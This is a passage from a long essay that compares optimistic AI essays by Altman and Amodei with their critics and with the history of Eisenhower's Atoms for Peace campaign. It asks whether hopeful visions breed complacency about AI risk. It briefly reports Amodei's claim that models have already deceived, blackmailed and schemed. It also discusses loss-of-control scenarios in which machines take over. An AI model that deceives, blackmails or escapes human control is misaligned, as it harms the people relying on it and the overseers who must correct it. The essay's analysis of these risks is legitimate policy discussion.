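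This time he discusses alignment. He warns that a small misalignment in a product with hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm, and that whole classes of jobs will disappear. His plan is first to solve alignment, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He begins the second step with the word "then", which is his clearest statement that alignment has to be solved first.

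He defines alignment as guaranteeing that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long term. His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. The example is easy to understand, but people have lived with such feeds for years, so a newcomer could conclude that failed alignment would mainly waste people's time.

Other lines may suggest that most of the work is over. "The least-likely part of the work is behind us," Altman writes, and he describes most of the path ahead as lit. He seems to mean the science that made AI capable, but a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell that he isn't also talking about safety. He also writes that humanity is past the "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Fatalists are usually gloomy, but a cheerful reader who took this literally could also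 decide that the outcome is settled, and would then have no reason to write to anyone about the risks.

Some of Altman's forecasts have held up. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Readers who notice this may trust Altman's other predictions more. But a correct forecast of what AI can do is not evidence that people will keep control of it, and if the capabilities arrive when he predicted, less time remains for his first step.

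### How much of each essay is about danger

In the table below, the word counts for danger include every word of any sentence that mentions a harm AI might do or a way to prevent one. The last column includes only sentences about safety, alignment or loss of control over AI. The counts exclude titles and footnotes, and the figures for Amodei's much longer essay are estimates.

| Essay | Words | Any danger | Alignment or loss of control |
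|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | 1,100 | 15% | None |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | About 14,000 | About 10% | 0.2% (one sentence) |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 1,740 | 17% | 9% |

Another reader might classify some sentences differently. Excluding the sentences about jobs would lower Altman's shares to 10% and 15%, and excluding those about Amodei's strategy for keeping autocracies from leading in AI would lower his to about 8%.

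These figures misleadingly make Amodei seem the least interested in danger. His essay contains about 1,400 words on the subject, which is longer than *The Intelligence Age* in its entirety, and he mentions risk in his first sentence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, the passage on "serious challenges" comes only after three quarters of the text. The last column is more informative because it shows how little a newcomer would learn about alignment from any of the three essays, none of which mentions human extinction.

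### Advice that can't wait for the condition

Amodei said that he was describing success, which is a good defence for leaving failure out of the passages about disease. Their predictions apply only if alignment succeeds, in which case they may be right.

The defence is much weaker for Amodei's advice on how to reach that world. He recommends an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in AI by securing its supply of chips, "scaling quickly" and delaying its adversaries' access to the same resources. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, an offer he compares to Atoms for Peace. Governments would have to follow this advice before anyone knew whether alignment would succeed, so whether the advice is good depends partly on the chance of failure, even though the essay is about success.

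The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy the same month. Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, calls it a suicide race. Winning an arms race leaves a country stronger than its rival. In a suicide race, both sides lose if either reaches the finish, because the machines take control. His argument goes as follows:

- If the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety in order to win.
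- People are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it.
- A faster race will therefore probably produce an AGI that nobody controls, whichever country builds it.

Tegmark points out that supporters of the entente accept that machines could take over, but predict that they themselves won't lose control. He does not think current safety methods justify that prediction, because he believes most of them train a model to avoid bad outputs rather than bad goals.

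One commenter on Tegmark's post suggested that the real disagreement is about which disaster is more likely. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody intervenes, well above his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. With estimates like these, a race could reduce the total risk even if it made losing control of AI much more likely. For example, if the chance of permanent authoritarianism without a race is 60%, the chance of losing control is 10%, and the two are independent, then the chance of avoiding both is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If a race halved the chance of authoritarianism to 30%, it would improve those odds as long as the chance of losing control stayed below about 49%, since 0.7 × 0.51 is also about 36%.

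Tegmark would reject both parts of this calculation, because he thinks racing makes loss of control overwhelmingly likely and China's response would cancel much of the advantage. Someone who accepts Amodei's advice without noticing its condition is treating the chance of losing control as zero, which makes almost any lead look worth having.

Tegmark offers a positive vision of his own. He thinks that "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them do specific things, could transform medicine, cut road deaths and produce abundant goods. He would have AGI wait until its makers could give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do, and he thinks the wait would be worth it even if it took another couple of decades. For anyone who shares Bostrom's concern for people alive today, it matters how many would die during that wait, which depends on whether tool AI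 is as good at medicine as Tegmark expects. But Tegmark's essay covers the risks and what governments could do about them, while Amodei's contains almost nothing about the risks.

### "Solve alignment" as a plan

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had a different complaint about Altman's two steps. His June 2025 response, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, goes through the essay almost line by line and sums up its alignment plan as solving alignment. Altman doesn't explain how to do this or suggest that it might be hard.

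Zvi also thinks the two steps conflict. Altman wants AI to do what people collectively want, to give individual users a lot of freedom, and to spread access as widely as possible. When a user wants something that most people don't, the AI can't satisfy both, and somebody has to decide which comes first. Altman leaves that decision to a conversation he thinks society should start soon. Zvi doubts society can have that conversation, and accuses Altman of avoiding it himself.

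Zvi's sharpest criticism is of Altman's belief that people can adapt to almost anything. Zvi argues that people have adapted to new tools and new jobs, but they can't adapt to being killed or easily compete with a mind that does everything better. Altman's prediction that people will still swim in lakes assumes that they will still be alive, and Zvi worries that they may not be.

Not everyone he quotes agrees. The researcher Eli Lifland feared that the example of social media gave the wrong impression, because his main worry is that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, another researcher, thought Altman wildly optimistic but not wrong about the target. Ladish has a point, since Altman presented chips and energy as the way forward in 2024 but put alignment first in 2025. Readers of the second essay at least learn that alignment is an unsolved problem.

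Zvi seems to have become more critical of Amodei. In October 2024 he called *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly good, but noted that it assumed people had solved alignment and control. Eight months later he grouped it with Altman's essay as wish fulfilment that dismisses the important concerns. The two judgements are compatible, since an essay can describe the benefits well and still skip the difficult part. He also concedes that some people need to hear how good the future could be. If he is right, the essays are most useful to people who had never thought AI could matter much, who are also the least likely to know what the essays leave out.

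### The word "extinction"

After *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared, a LessWrong commenter accused Anthropic of giving the public a filtered account of its beliefs, one that covered the benefits of AI in thousands of words but left out the worst danger. The commenter reported that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's, and that "existential" appeared only three times. Anthropic wrote instead about "catastrophic" risk, a term that can also cover an accident costing $100 million. OpenAI, by contrast, had mentioned human extinction on a page about its alignment research.

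Others replied that Amodei had not hidden his views. In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, he treated existential risk as a serious possibility. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that year, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

These replies answer the charge that he concealed his beliefs, but not the complaint about what most people would read. Few people look up Senate testimony, and a signature under one sentence explains nothing. What the letter-writer sees matters more to the question of complacency than what she could have found. Still, a missing word is weak evidence by itself, because someone can describe machines taking over the world without using the word "extinction", as Amodei later did.

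The same commenter doubted that Amodei would soon follow his essay with an equally thorough and readable account of the existential threats. Amodei published one 15 months later.

### Essays by people with something to sell

Both men run companies that sell AI and need investors, so many readers suspect a commercial motive. *The Intelligence Age* appeared when OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion and had just launched a new model. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler asked whether Altman timed the essay to help close the deal or soften the reaction to it. He also considered more innocent explanations, such as Altman having some free time, and the date is consistent with all of them.

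The suspicion extends beyond opponents of AI. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter that strongly favours technological growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher. It compares many of his statements to "hustles" and summarises his 2025 essay as claiming that AI is "all upside". This summary exaggerates, since about a sixth of the essay discusses harms and how to prevent them.

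Amodei acknowledged that AI companies that talk about AI's benefits can sound like propagandists, and wrote that spending too much time promoting one's own business is bad for the soul. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* accepts that money, fame and power play a part, but rejects the view that the essay is only a sales pitch. It argues that nobody makes progress by dwelling on everything that can go wrong.

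An author's motive for making a prediction doesn't show that the prediction is false. If powerful AI would cure most diseases, it would do so no matter who profits. Motive is more useful for explaining what an author leaves out. The head of an AI company has little to gain from explaining why its product might escape control, and one person Zvi quotes says they can't blame Altman, because Altman's incentives make it hard for him to say anything else. Tegmark adds that tobacco and oil companies also produced creative arguments against regulation, though he doesn't try to prove that Amodei was doing the same.

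People who distrust the companies often say their warnings are marketing too, since only a very powerful product could end the world. But most heads of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, also sell AI, and they dismiss or play down the risk of extinction. If alarm were simply good for sales, more of them would probably use it.

### Amodei turns to the risks

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) described the dangers he had mostly set aside. Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted to jar people and provoke a public debate.

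Amodei returns to the country of geniuses, but now asks how a national security adviser would react if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The adviser would have to consider five dangers: the country might have hostile goals of its own, terrorists might use its citizens as mercenaries, a dictator or company might use them to seize power, they might put everyone else out of work, and the world might change too fast to remain stable. Amodei imagines the adviser calling the country possibly the most serious national security threat ever.

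On alignment, he argues that models pick up strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of it will be both persistent and destructive, and that a sufficiently capable model could then be an existential danger. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He rejects the extreme view that AI will simply do what its makers trained it to do, arguing that models have already deceived, blackmailed and schemed, and that training one is more like growing something than building it. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power and destroy humanity, which he considers a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof.

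Zvi reviewed the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought much of it was good and came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic, but he also saw major problems. He thought the essay was most useful for people who know the basics and are willing to listen because of who wrote it.

Researchers who study mental contrasting recommend imagining an attractive future and then the obstacles to it, and the two essays together come close to that combination. But they appeared 15 months apart, and nobody knows how many people read both. Readers of Roniger's mixed article went from fear to hope within a few minutes.

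The second essay is also some evidence that an author can write a positive vision without becoming complacent. Amodei was still concerned about the risks after writing thousands of words about a world without disease. He is an unusual case, however, because he runs a company that employs many safety researchers. He was also still building the technology. Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, and Amodei wrote that this was already speeding up work on its next models. By contrast, Fortune reported in July 2026 that Altman was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, in a story that also mentioned the Hugging Face incident.

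### Whether the essays changed politics

Amodei complains in the 2026 essay that the pendulum has swung, so that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions". He writes that many American policymakers seem to think there is nothing to worry about, and that some deny any risks exist. He blames a backlash, arguing that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest voices on AI risk, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He doesn't consider whether optimistic essays, including his own, contributed.

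The dates rule out part of that possibility. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* four months later, so it could have reinforced the change but not started it. The two 2024 essays came before the speech, but so did an American presidential election, a surge of investment and growing rivalry with China, each of which gave politicians a stronger reason to favour AI than an essay could.

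The essays are also unlikely to have worked by calming voters. Ars Technica puts the readership of *The Gentle Singularity* at nearly 600,000, which would be roughly one American adult in 450 even if every reader were an American adult. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose between 2025 and 2026, so politicians who began to emphasise AI's opportunities were not responding to a public that had stopped worrying.

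*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev) argues that narratives constrain what governments decide. That suggests a more plausible route, because it could happen without anyone changing their estimate of the risk. An official who thinks of AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies will see a slowdown as helping the other side, even if she finds the technology frightening. Amodei's passage on the entente fits this description better than anything else in the three essays. If the passage had an effect, it made speed seem responsible rather than making the danger seem small.

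But Amodei credited the strategy to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and Tegmark described it as already gaining support among national security officials and technologists. Amodei probably contributed his reputation, since an official who wanted to move fast could now cite the head of a company known for its caution. One commenter on Tegmark's post had long feared a military race to AGI, but had not expected "the good guys" at Anthropic to encourage it.

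On this evidence, the essays mostly followed a change that had other causes, though Amodei's essay may have made one part of that change more respectable. His own explanation is no better supported, because frightening messages without a remedy did not backfire on average in the studies Tannenbaum and colleagues combined. Those studies, however, measured individual rather than political reactions.

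Because "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is an unusual phrase, researchers could search for it in speeches, hearings and policy papers, note when each official first used it, and check whether that official had already opposed safety rules. They could also check whether officials who borrowed the phrase mentioned that Amodei was describing a world in which everything goes right.

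## Atoms for Peace and the nuclear optimism of the 1950s

Atoms for Peace was President Dwight Eisenhower's campaign for civilian nuclear technology, and Amodei cites it as a model for the offer he wants democracies to make. From 1953, the US government told the world that nuclear science would bring electricity, food and health, while using the same science to build thousands of nuclear weapons. Few positive visions of a dangerous technology have had so much official support, and historians can trace the effects of this one over seventy years.

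### A warning that became a promise

Atoms for Peace grew out of a plan to make Americans worry more. In January 1953, a panel of government consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer reported that the Soviet Union would one day have enough bombs to destroy American civilisation, however many the United States had. The panel thought the public had not understood this. "The present danger is not of hysteria but of complacency," it wrote, and it asked the government to speak candidly.

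Eisenhower's advisers took up the idea as Operation Candor, a planned series of speeches. Chernus writes in *Candor And Korea* that they wanted a better-informed public to support high military spending, and the taxes to pay for it, for as long as the Cold War lasted. Eisenhower had given a well-received speech about peace in April, and his administration feared that such talk would make Americans unwilling to bear these costs. It also feared panic. A committee therefore recommended a middle path to guard against "extreme public reactions".

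By July, Eisenhower was rejecting drafts because they were too gloomy. He complained that they offered "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end", and said he didn't want to scare the country to death. In *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, from a newsletter on nuclear history, johnw asks whether the drafts were at fault or the situation itself was that gloomy. Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the bomb and reactor programmes, opposed Candor altogether. He said it implied that the government had not been candid before.

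Eisenhower himself seems to have come up with the solution, an international pool of nuclear material. C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, who had been drafting the speeches, traced the idea to a memorandum that Eisenhower sent Strauss in August 1953. Jackson's account is in a 1955 letter that appears in the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*.

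Eisenhower presented the idea to the United Nations on 8 December. His speech was much more candid about the danger of nuclear weapons than its reputation suggests. *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953) devotes about 870 of its roughly 3,000 words to that danger. Eisenhower said that a single air group could now carry more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in the Second World War, that no defence could guarantee a city's safety, and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn to make such weapons. He gave only two sentences, or 35 words, to what atomic energy would do for agriculture, medicine and places short of electricity. Danger takes up about 28% of the speech, compared with 10% to 17% of the optimistic essays by Altman and Amodei.

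He also attached a condition, saying that atomic energy could become a great boon "if the fearful trend of atomic military build-up can be reversed". To help reverse it, he proposed that governments give uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to peaceful projects. The contributions would be small at first. He thought the plan's great virtue was that countries could start without agreeing on a system of worldwide inspection. He hoped it would "hasten the day when fear of the atom will begin to disappear".

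The plan was weak as arms control because a country could give away some of its nuclear material and still produce more for bombs. Its arsenal could keep growing unless it gave material away faster than it made it.

### Selling the peaceful atom

The publicity that followed mostly left out the condition. The historian Jacob Hamblin, in *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* (2021), describes how the administration worked with friendly journalists, above all William Laurence of *The New York Times*. Laurence wrote as if the world had a fixed supply of uranium, so that using more for peace would leave less for war. He didn't account for the plutonium that uranium reactors make, which countries can use in bombs. By February 1954, officials had drafted a plan to promote the proposal at home and abroad (Eisenhower Foundation, *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's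 Atoms for Peace*, 1954).

Later that year, Strauss told a meeting of science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted that famine would end and that people would live far longer once they understood what causes ageing. Defenders of nuclear power have since argued that he meant fusion, which was then a secret programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers and concludes that he meant ordinary fission reactors.

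Electricity companies disliked the prediction. One company president called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and a trade magazine called it a delusion. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that nobody had taken Strauss very seriously. But Laurence did, and told newspaper readers that extremely cheap nuclear fuel was probably less than a decade away. The people who knew most about electricity were the hardest to impress, just as safety researchers are probably harder to reassure about AI than newcomers.

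In August 1955, 1,200 scientists from 72 countries met in Geneva for the first international conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Time's *The Atomic Future* described them as adventurous optimists, and one AEC commissioner was delighted that everybody now felt able to talk freely. The American exhibit stressed safety and productivity. Paprika!'s *The Atom on Display* contrasts it with a Soviet reactor display that urged visitors to build a communist society with the help of the atom. The Soviet display encouraged visitors to act, but by spreading the technology rather than by reducing the danger from bombs.

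Walt Disney's *Our Friend the Atom* aired on American television in 1957. Disney introduced it with a model of the submarine USS *Nautilus*, which he called the first example of the atom's useful power, without mentioning that it was a warship. The narrator then told the story of a fisherman who frees a genie from a vessel. The genie threatens to kill him, but the fisherman tames it and receives three wishes: power, food and health, and peace. The film thus presented the atom as a danger that had passed. Businesses bought prints for schools. *A is for atom*, a study of such educational films, argues that they helped create a generation with a positive view of atomic energy.

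The AEC also wanted to make peaceful use of the bombs themselves. Under Project Plowshare, which began in 1957, its scientists planned to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. They set off 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973, but never developed a commercial use.

### Ten years of fear

Fear was very high in the later 1950s, when any complacency about nuclear war caused by pleasant pictures of the atom should have appeared. On 1 March 1954, less than three months after Eisenhower's speech, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The historian Paul Boyer reports in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that the tests that spring spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959, strontium-90,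 a radioactive substance that collects in bones, began to appear in wheat and milk.

Protest grew as the evidence accumulated. In 1957, peace activists started the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which ran newspaper advertisements and drew thousands of people to a rally in New York in 1960. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt to nuclear tests. That year, 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem.

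Eisenhower had wanted fear of the atom to begin to disappear, but six years later most Americans named war as their top concern, though they might have been even more afraid without the campaign. Even with help from Disney and *The New York Times*, the government could not calm the public while its own bomb tests were contaminating milk. One essay by the head of an AI company is unlikely to do better if the news is full of AI systems misbehaving.

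Japan is the best example of the campaign changing people's minds. According to Hamblin, the Japanese distrusted atomic energy in the late 1940s and were furious about American tests in mid-1954, but within a year or two had come to favour peaceful reactors. American officials took the credit, though the newspaper owner Matsutarō Shōriki did much of the promotion, for his own reasons. Meanwhile, a Japanese petition against hydrogen bombs collected tens of millions of signatures. Many people evidently wanted the power stations and still opposed the bombs, just as many Americans now expect medical progress from AI and want stricter rules for it.

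American officials also worried that fear would lead to fatalism. Eisenhower's civil defence director complained to the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a 1959 film in which radiation kills the last people on Earth, produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and discouraged people from preparing. Government analysts were also concerned that the film might make audiences want to ban nuclear weapons. The years after its release were among the most active of the protest movement. Campaigners had a remedy that anyone could understand and ask for, an end to nuclear tests. That fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that frightening messages work better when they say a recommended action is effective.

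### Why Americans went quiet after 1963

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. American protest then collapsed. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention the following spring, and the organisation disbanded. By 1965, the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen from 64% to 16%. In 1969, when pollsters asked for the two or three most important problems, 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war and 63% mentioned Vietnam.

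Both superpowers kept building nuclear missiles after the treaty, and the United States developed ones that could carry several warheads to separate targets. Boyer points out that the United States also conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, although the later tests were all underground.

Boyer counts the peaceful atom among several causes of the quiet. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC through most of the 1960s, described a future of cheap power, medical wonders and abundant food. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson called nuclear power the key to a golden age. The same year, Seaborg gave a speech titled "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and answered no without mentioning weapons, although Eisenhower had said that the good future depended on reversing the arms race. Boyer thinks there was a "psychological trade-off" in which attractive images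 of the atom partly hid the frightening ones. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a similar observation at the time, calling hopes for civilian nuclear energy an "emotional counterweight" to nuclear destruction.

This is the best historical support for the worry about complacency, but the dates don't fit very well. Boyer himself says that the reactor programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and his examples of enthusiasm come mostly from 1967 onwards. Concern about war had already collapsed by 1965, so optimism about peaceful nuclear power probably didn't cause the decline, though it could have helped to sustain it. Boyer's evidence for the trade-off consists of speeches, articles and observers' impressions, with no survey showing that the people who were most hopeful about reactors were the ones who stopped worrying about bombs.

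The other causes he gives fit the dates better. The treaty looked like progress, and tests moved underground, where television couldn't film them. Strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that large arsenals prevented war. Most of the activists, including SANE's, turned to Vietnam because people were dying there every day. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some campaigners were exhausted after ten years.

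The fall from 64% to 16% also exaggerates how much people's fear declined. Pollsters had asked which problem was most urgent, so a new problem could push nuclear war down the list even if people were just as afraid of it. Pollsters who asked Americans directly about nuclear war found that their beliefs changed very little over the four decades after Hiroshima. Some of the decline in fear was also reasonable. Boyer accepts that war had become less likely as relations with the Soviet Union improved, although a war would have been more destructive than before.

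The test ban seems to have done more to calm the public than any vision of a nuclear utopia. It stopped most of the fallout, the part of the danger that people could find in their children's milk, but left the weapons in place. Bernard Feld, a physicist who worked on arms control, called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". The protesters had won a real improvement, and many stopped campaigning. An AI law that ended visible harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice, could likewise reassure people without making powerful systems any easier to control.

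### Reactor safety as a solved problem

The campaign may have had more influence on how officials handled the risk of reactor accidents. In 1954, Congress made the AEC responsible for both encouraging a nuclear power industry and regulating its safety. An AEC official who delayed a reactor over a safety concern was therefore also delaying the industry the agency was supposed to encourage. Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974.

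In 1957, the year of Disney's film, the AEC published a study of reactor accidents known as WASH-740. It estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The scientists thought such an accident extremely unlikely but could not give a precise probability. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A few months later, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and freed the industry from paying anything beyond the combined $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case property damage.

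The people who wrote and used this study did not believe that safety was a solved problem, or the industry would not have needed the Act. They let the industry grow before anyone had solved the problem, and left the public to bear most of the loss from a worst-case accident. That risk may have been defensible, and no American power reactor has had an accident on that scale, but viewers of *Our Friend the Atom* had no reason to suspect that anyone was taking it.

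The AEC's later secrecy is harder to defend. In the mid-1960s, it had scientists update the study for the larger reactors that companies were planning. Their worst case was far more deadly, and the AEC kept the results from the public until 1973. This is better evidence than any cartoon that promoting a technology can interfere with attention to its risks. The AEC was still aware of the danger, but it knew that publishing the estimates would hurt the industry it was supposed to encourage. A company that sells an AI model and also decides which of the model's safety tests to publish has a similar conflict of interest.

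### Whether optimism fed the arms race

The United States had about 1,200 nuclear warheads in 1953 and more than 18,000 in 1960. This buildup coincided with Atoms for Peace, but it had causes unrelated to hopes for civilian nuclear power. President Truman had ordered the factories that made the material for these weapons before Eisenhower took office, and Eisenhower had reason to want more warheads because they were cheaper than large armies.

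The campaign may have hidden the arms build-up rather than caused it. Hamblin argues that it gave the United States a positive agenda "at a time when genuine disarmament simply was not happening". Chernus reports that the administration had already decided against serious disarmament proposals while working on Operation Candor, so there was little disarmament effort for the campaign to divert. To show that hiding the build-up mattered, historians would need evidence that the public would otherwise have demanded fewer weapons. The success of the test-ban movement makes this conceivable, but most Americans in the 1950s feared the Soviet Union and wanted a strong defence. Operation Candor's planners expected a frightened public to pay for more weapons.

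Project Plowshare is a clearer example of a positive vision getting in the way of reducing risk. Its supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller, argued against a complete test ban partly because it would have stopped peaceful explosions. A nuclear explosive for digging a harbour works in the same way as a weapon, so a country that wanted to test weapons could claim that the explosions were for engineering.

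In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had insisted on inspections. India described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

### Civilian aid and the spread of weapons

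India's case might be unusual, so the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compared countries over the second half of the twentieth century. He found that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. Such aid gives a country trained scientists, equipment and sometimes material, which would make a weapons programme cheaper and more tempting.

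The causation could partly run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann tried to account for this, but secret intentions are difficult to measure. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, later found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He suggested that such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann studied nuclear aid, whereas Miller studied power programmes, and a country can receive aid without ever building a power station. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger depended heavily on what suppliers provided and what conditions they attached.

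Atoms for Peace also helped to create those conditions. The agency Eisenhower proposed opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His granddaughter Susan Eisenhower (2023) wrote in *An Initiative that Changed the World* that it does an extraordinary job of providing nuclear security. It never became the bank of nuclear material he had proposed. Its greatest contribution to safety has been its safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which it checks that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons. Eisenhower had hoped to postpone inspection, and he recommended his plan partly because it could begin without a worldwide inspection system.

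The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 depended on a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers offered access to peaceful nuclear technology and promised to work towards disarmament. Boyer notes that in 1975 the countries most likely to build weapons had still not signed. The treaty could have seemed a failure then, but many of those countries joined later. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them.

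It is hard to say how much Atoms for Peace affected the spread of nuclear weapons. Without the programme, some countries would have learned to build reactors more slowly, and India might have tested a bomb later. But the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs by 1953, and other suppliers could have sold reactors without inspections. The positive vision seems to have increased the danger where suppliers handed over technology on trust, and reduced it where they required inspections.

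### What Eisenhower wanted

Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower meant what he said in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. According to its description, Chernus's *Apocalypse Management* concludes that, contrary to what most historians think, Eisenhower never sought a genuine reconciliation with the Soviet Union and always assumed a permanent enemy. On this reading, the speech was meant to manage the public's fear during an endless Cold War. Chernus cites administration records showing that in March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons.

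According to a summary from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* treats Atoms for Peace as one of several propaganda campaigns that Eisenhower aimed at Americans as well as foreigners. John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* presents the benign atom as an instrument of foreign policy, and scientists as appealing to the international ideals of their profession while serving national interests. Hamblin calls the launch cynical because the government had no real civilian programme ready. American officials stalled when Japan and South Korea asked for help to build reactors.

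The AEC's official history, Hewlett and Holl's *Atoms for Peace and War 1953-1961* (1989), is more inclined to take Eisenhower at his word, as a president looking for a way out of the arms race. Jackson's letter gives this view some support. It credits the president with the idea of the pool, which suggests that the idea did not start as publicity, and Jackson, a publicist himself, had little to gain from giving the credit away. But Eisenhower could have sincerely wanted peace when he gave the speech while also expecting a long Cold War and enjoying the chance to embarrass his opponents.

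The dispute matters mainly for what we can learn from the case about AI. If Chernus and Osgood are right, the government deliberately tried to manage public fear, with far more money and influence than any essayist has, yet fear of nuclear war stayed high for a decade. That makes it less likely that a sincere author could make the public complacent by accident. The case also suggests looking for complacency inside the institutions that promote a technology, since the AEC kept its updated accident estimates from the public for years.

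### Reactors, bombs and AI

Historians can't observe the 1950s without Atoms for Peace, but they could partly test whether nuclear optimism reduced fear of nuclear war. In 1957, many American towns had no station that carried Disney's programmes. If pollsters' records show where people lived, researchers could compare fear of nuclear war in places that could and couldn't watch *Our Friend the Atom*, after adjusting for differences such as income and town size. The effect of one broadcast would probably be small, and the comparison would be less clear because schools later showed the film.

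Even a perfect answer about the 1950s would not transfer directly to AI. By 1953, the public knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, so people who heard about cheap electricity already had a picture of nuclear catastrophe in mind. Readers of essays on AI have no comparable picture of an AI catastrophe.

A power station and a bomb are also different machines, even though they share materials and expertise. Japanese voters could welcome nuclear power and sign a petition against the bomb, and inspectors could allow a reactor while counting its plutonium. With AI, the benefits and the danger may come from the same system. Tegmark tries to separate them by proposing to build controllable tools and postpone AGI, but inspectors would need something they could count, as they do with plutonium.

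## Whether work on good futures takes money and people from risk reduction

Atoms for Peace could not have diverted much effort from disarmament in the 1950s, because little work was being done on it. Work on AI risk now has large budgets and more than a thousand full-time staff, so positive visions could draw money and people away from it.

The displacement claim is that money, working time and attention spent on positive visions would otherwise have gone to reducing catastrophic risk. An evening the letter-writer spends reading Amodei's essay displaces her letter only if she would otherwise have written it that evening instead of watching television. A prize for hopeful films displaces safety research only if its sponsors would otherwise have funded that research.

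### Prizes and budgets

Most prizes for positive visions are small. In May 2026, Existential Hope (2026), the Foresight Institute's newsletter, announced an AI Futures Challenge with $10,000 in prizes. The institute offered the same amount for its meme prize. Anthony Aguirre ran a contest with the Future of Life Institute that offered over $100,000 in prizes for films, games, essays and policy proposals about how people can keep control of AI (Graphic Competitions, *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*).

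The Future Vision XPRIZE is far larger, at $3.5 million. Fortune (2026) reports that XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis is tired of doomsday films such as *Terminator* and wants optimistic science fiction. According to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, the winner gets $2.5 million to make a feature film, and each of five finalists gets $100,000.

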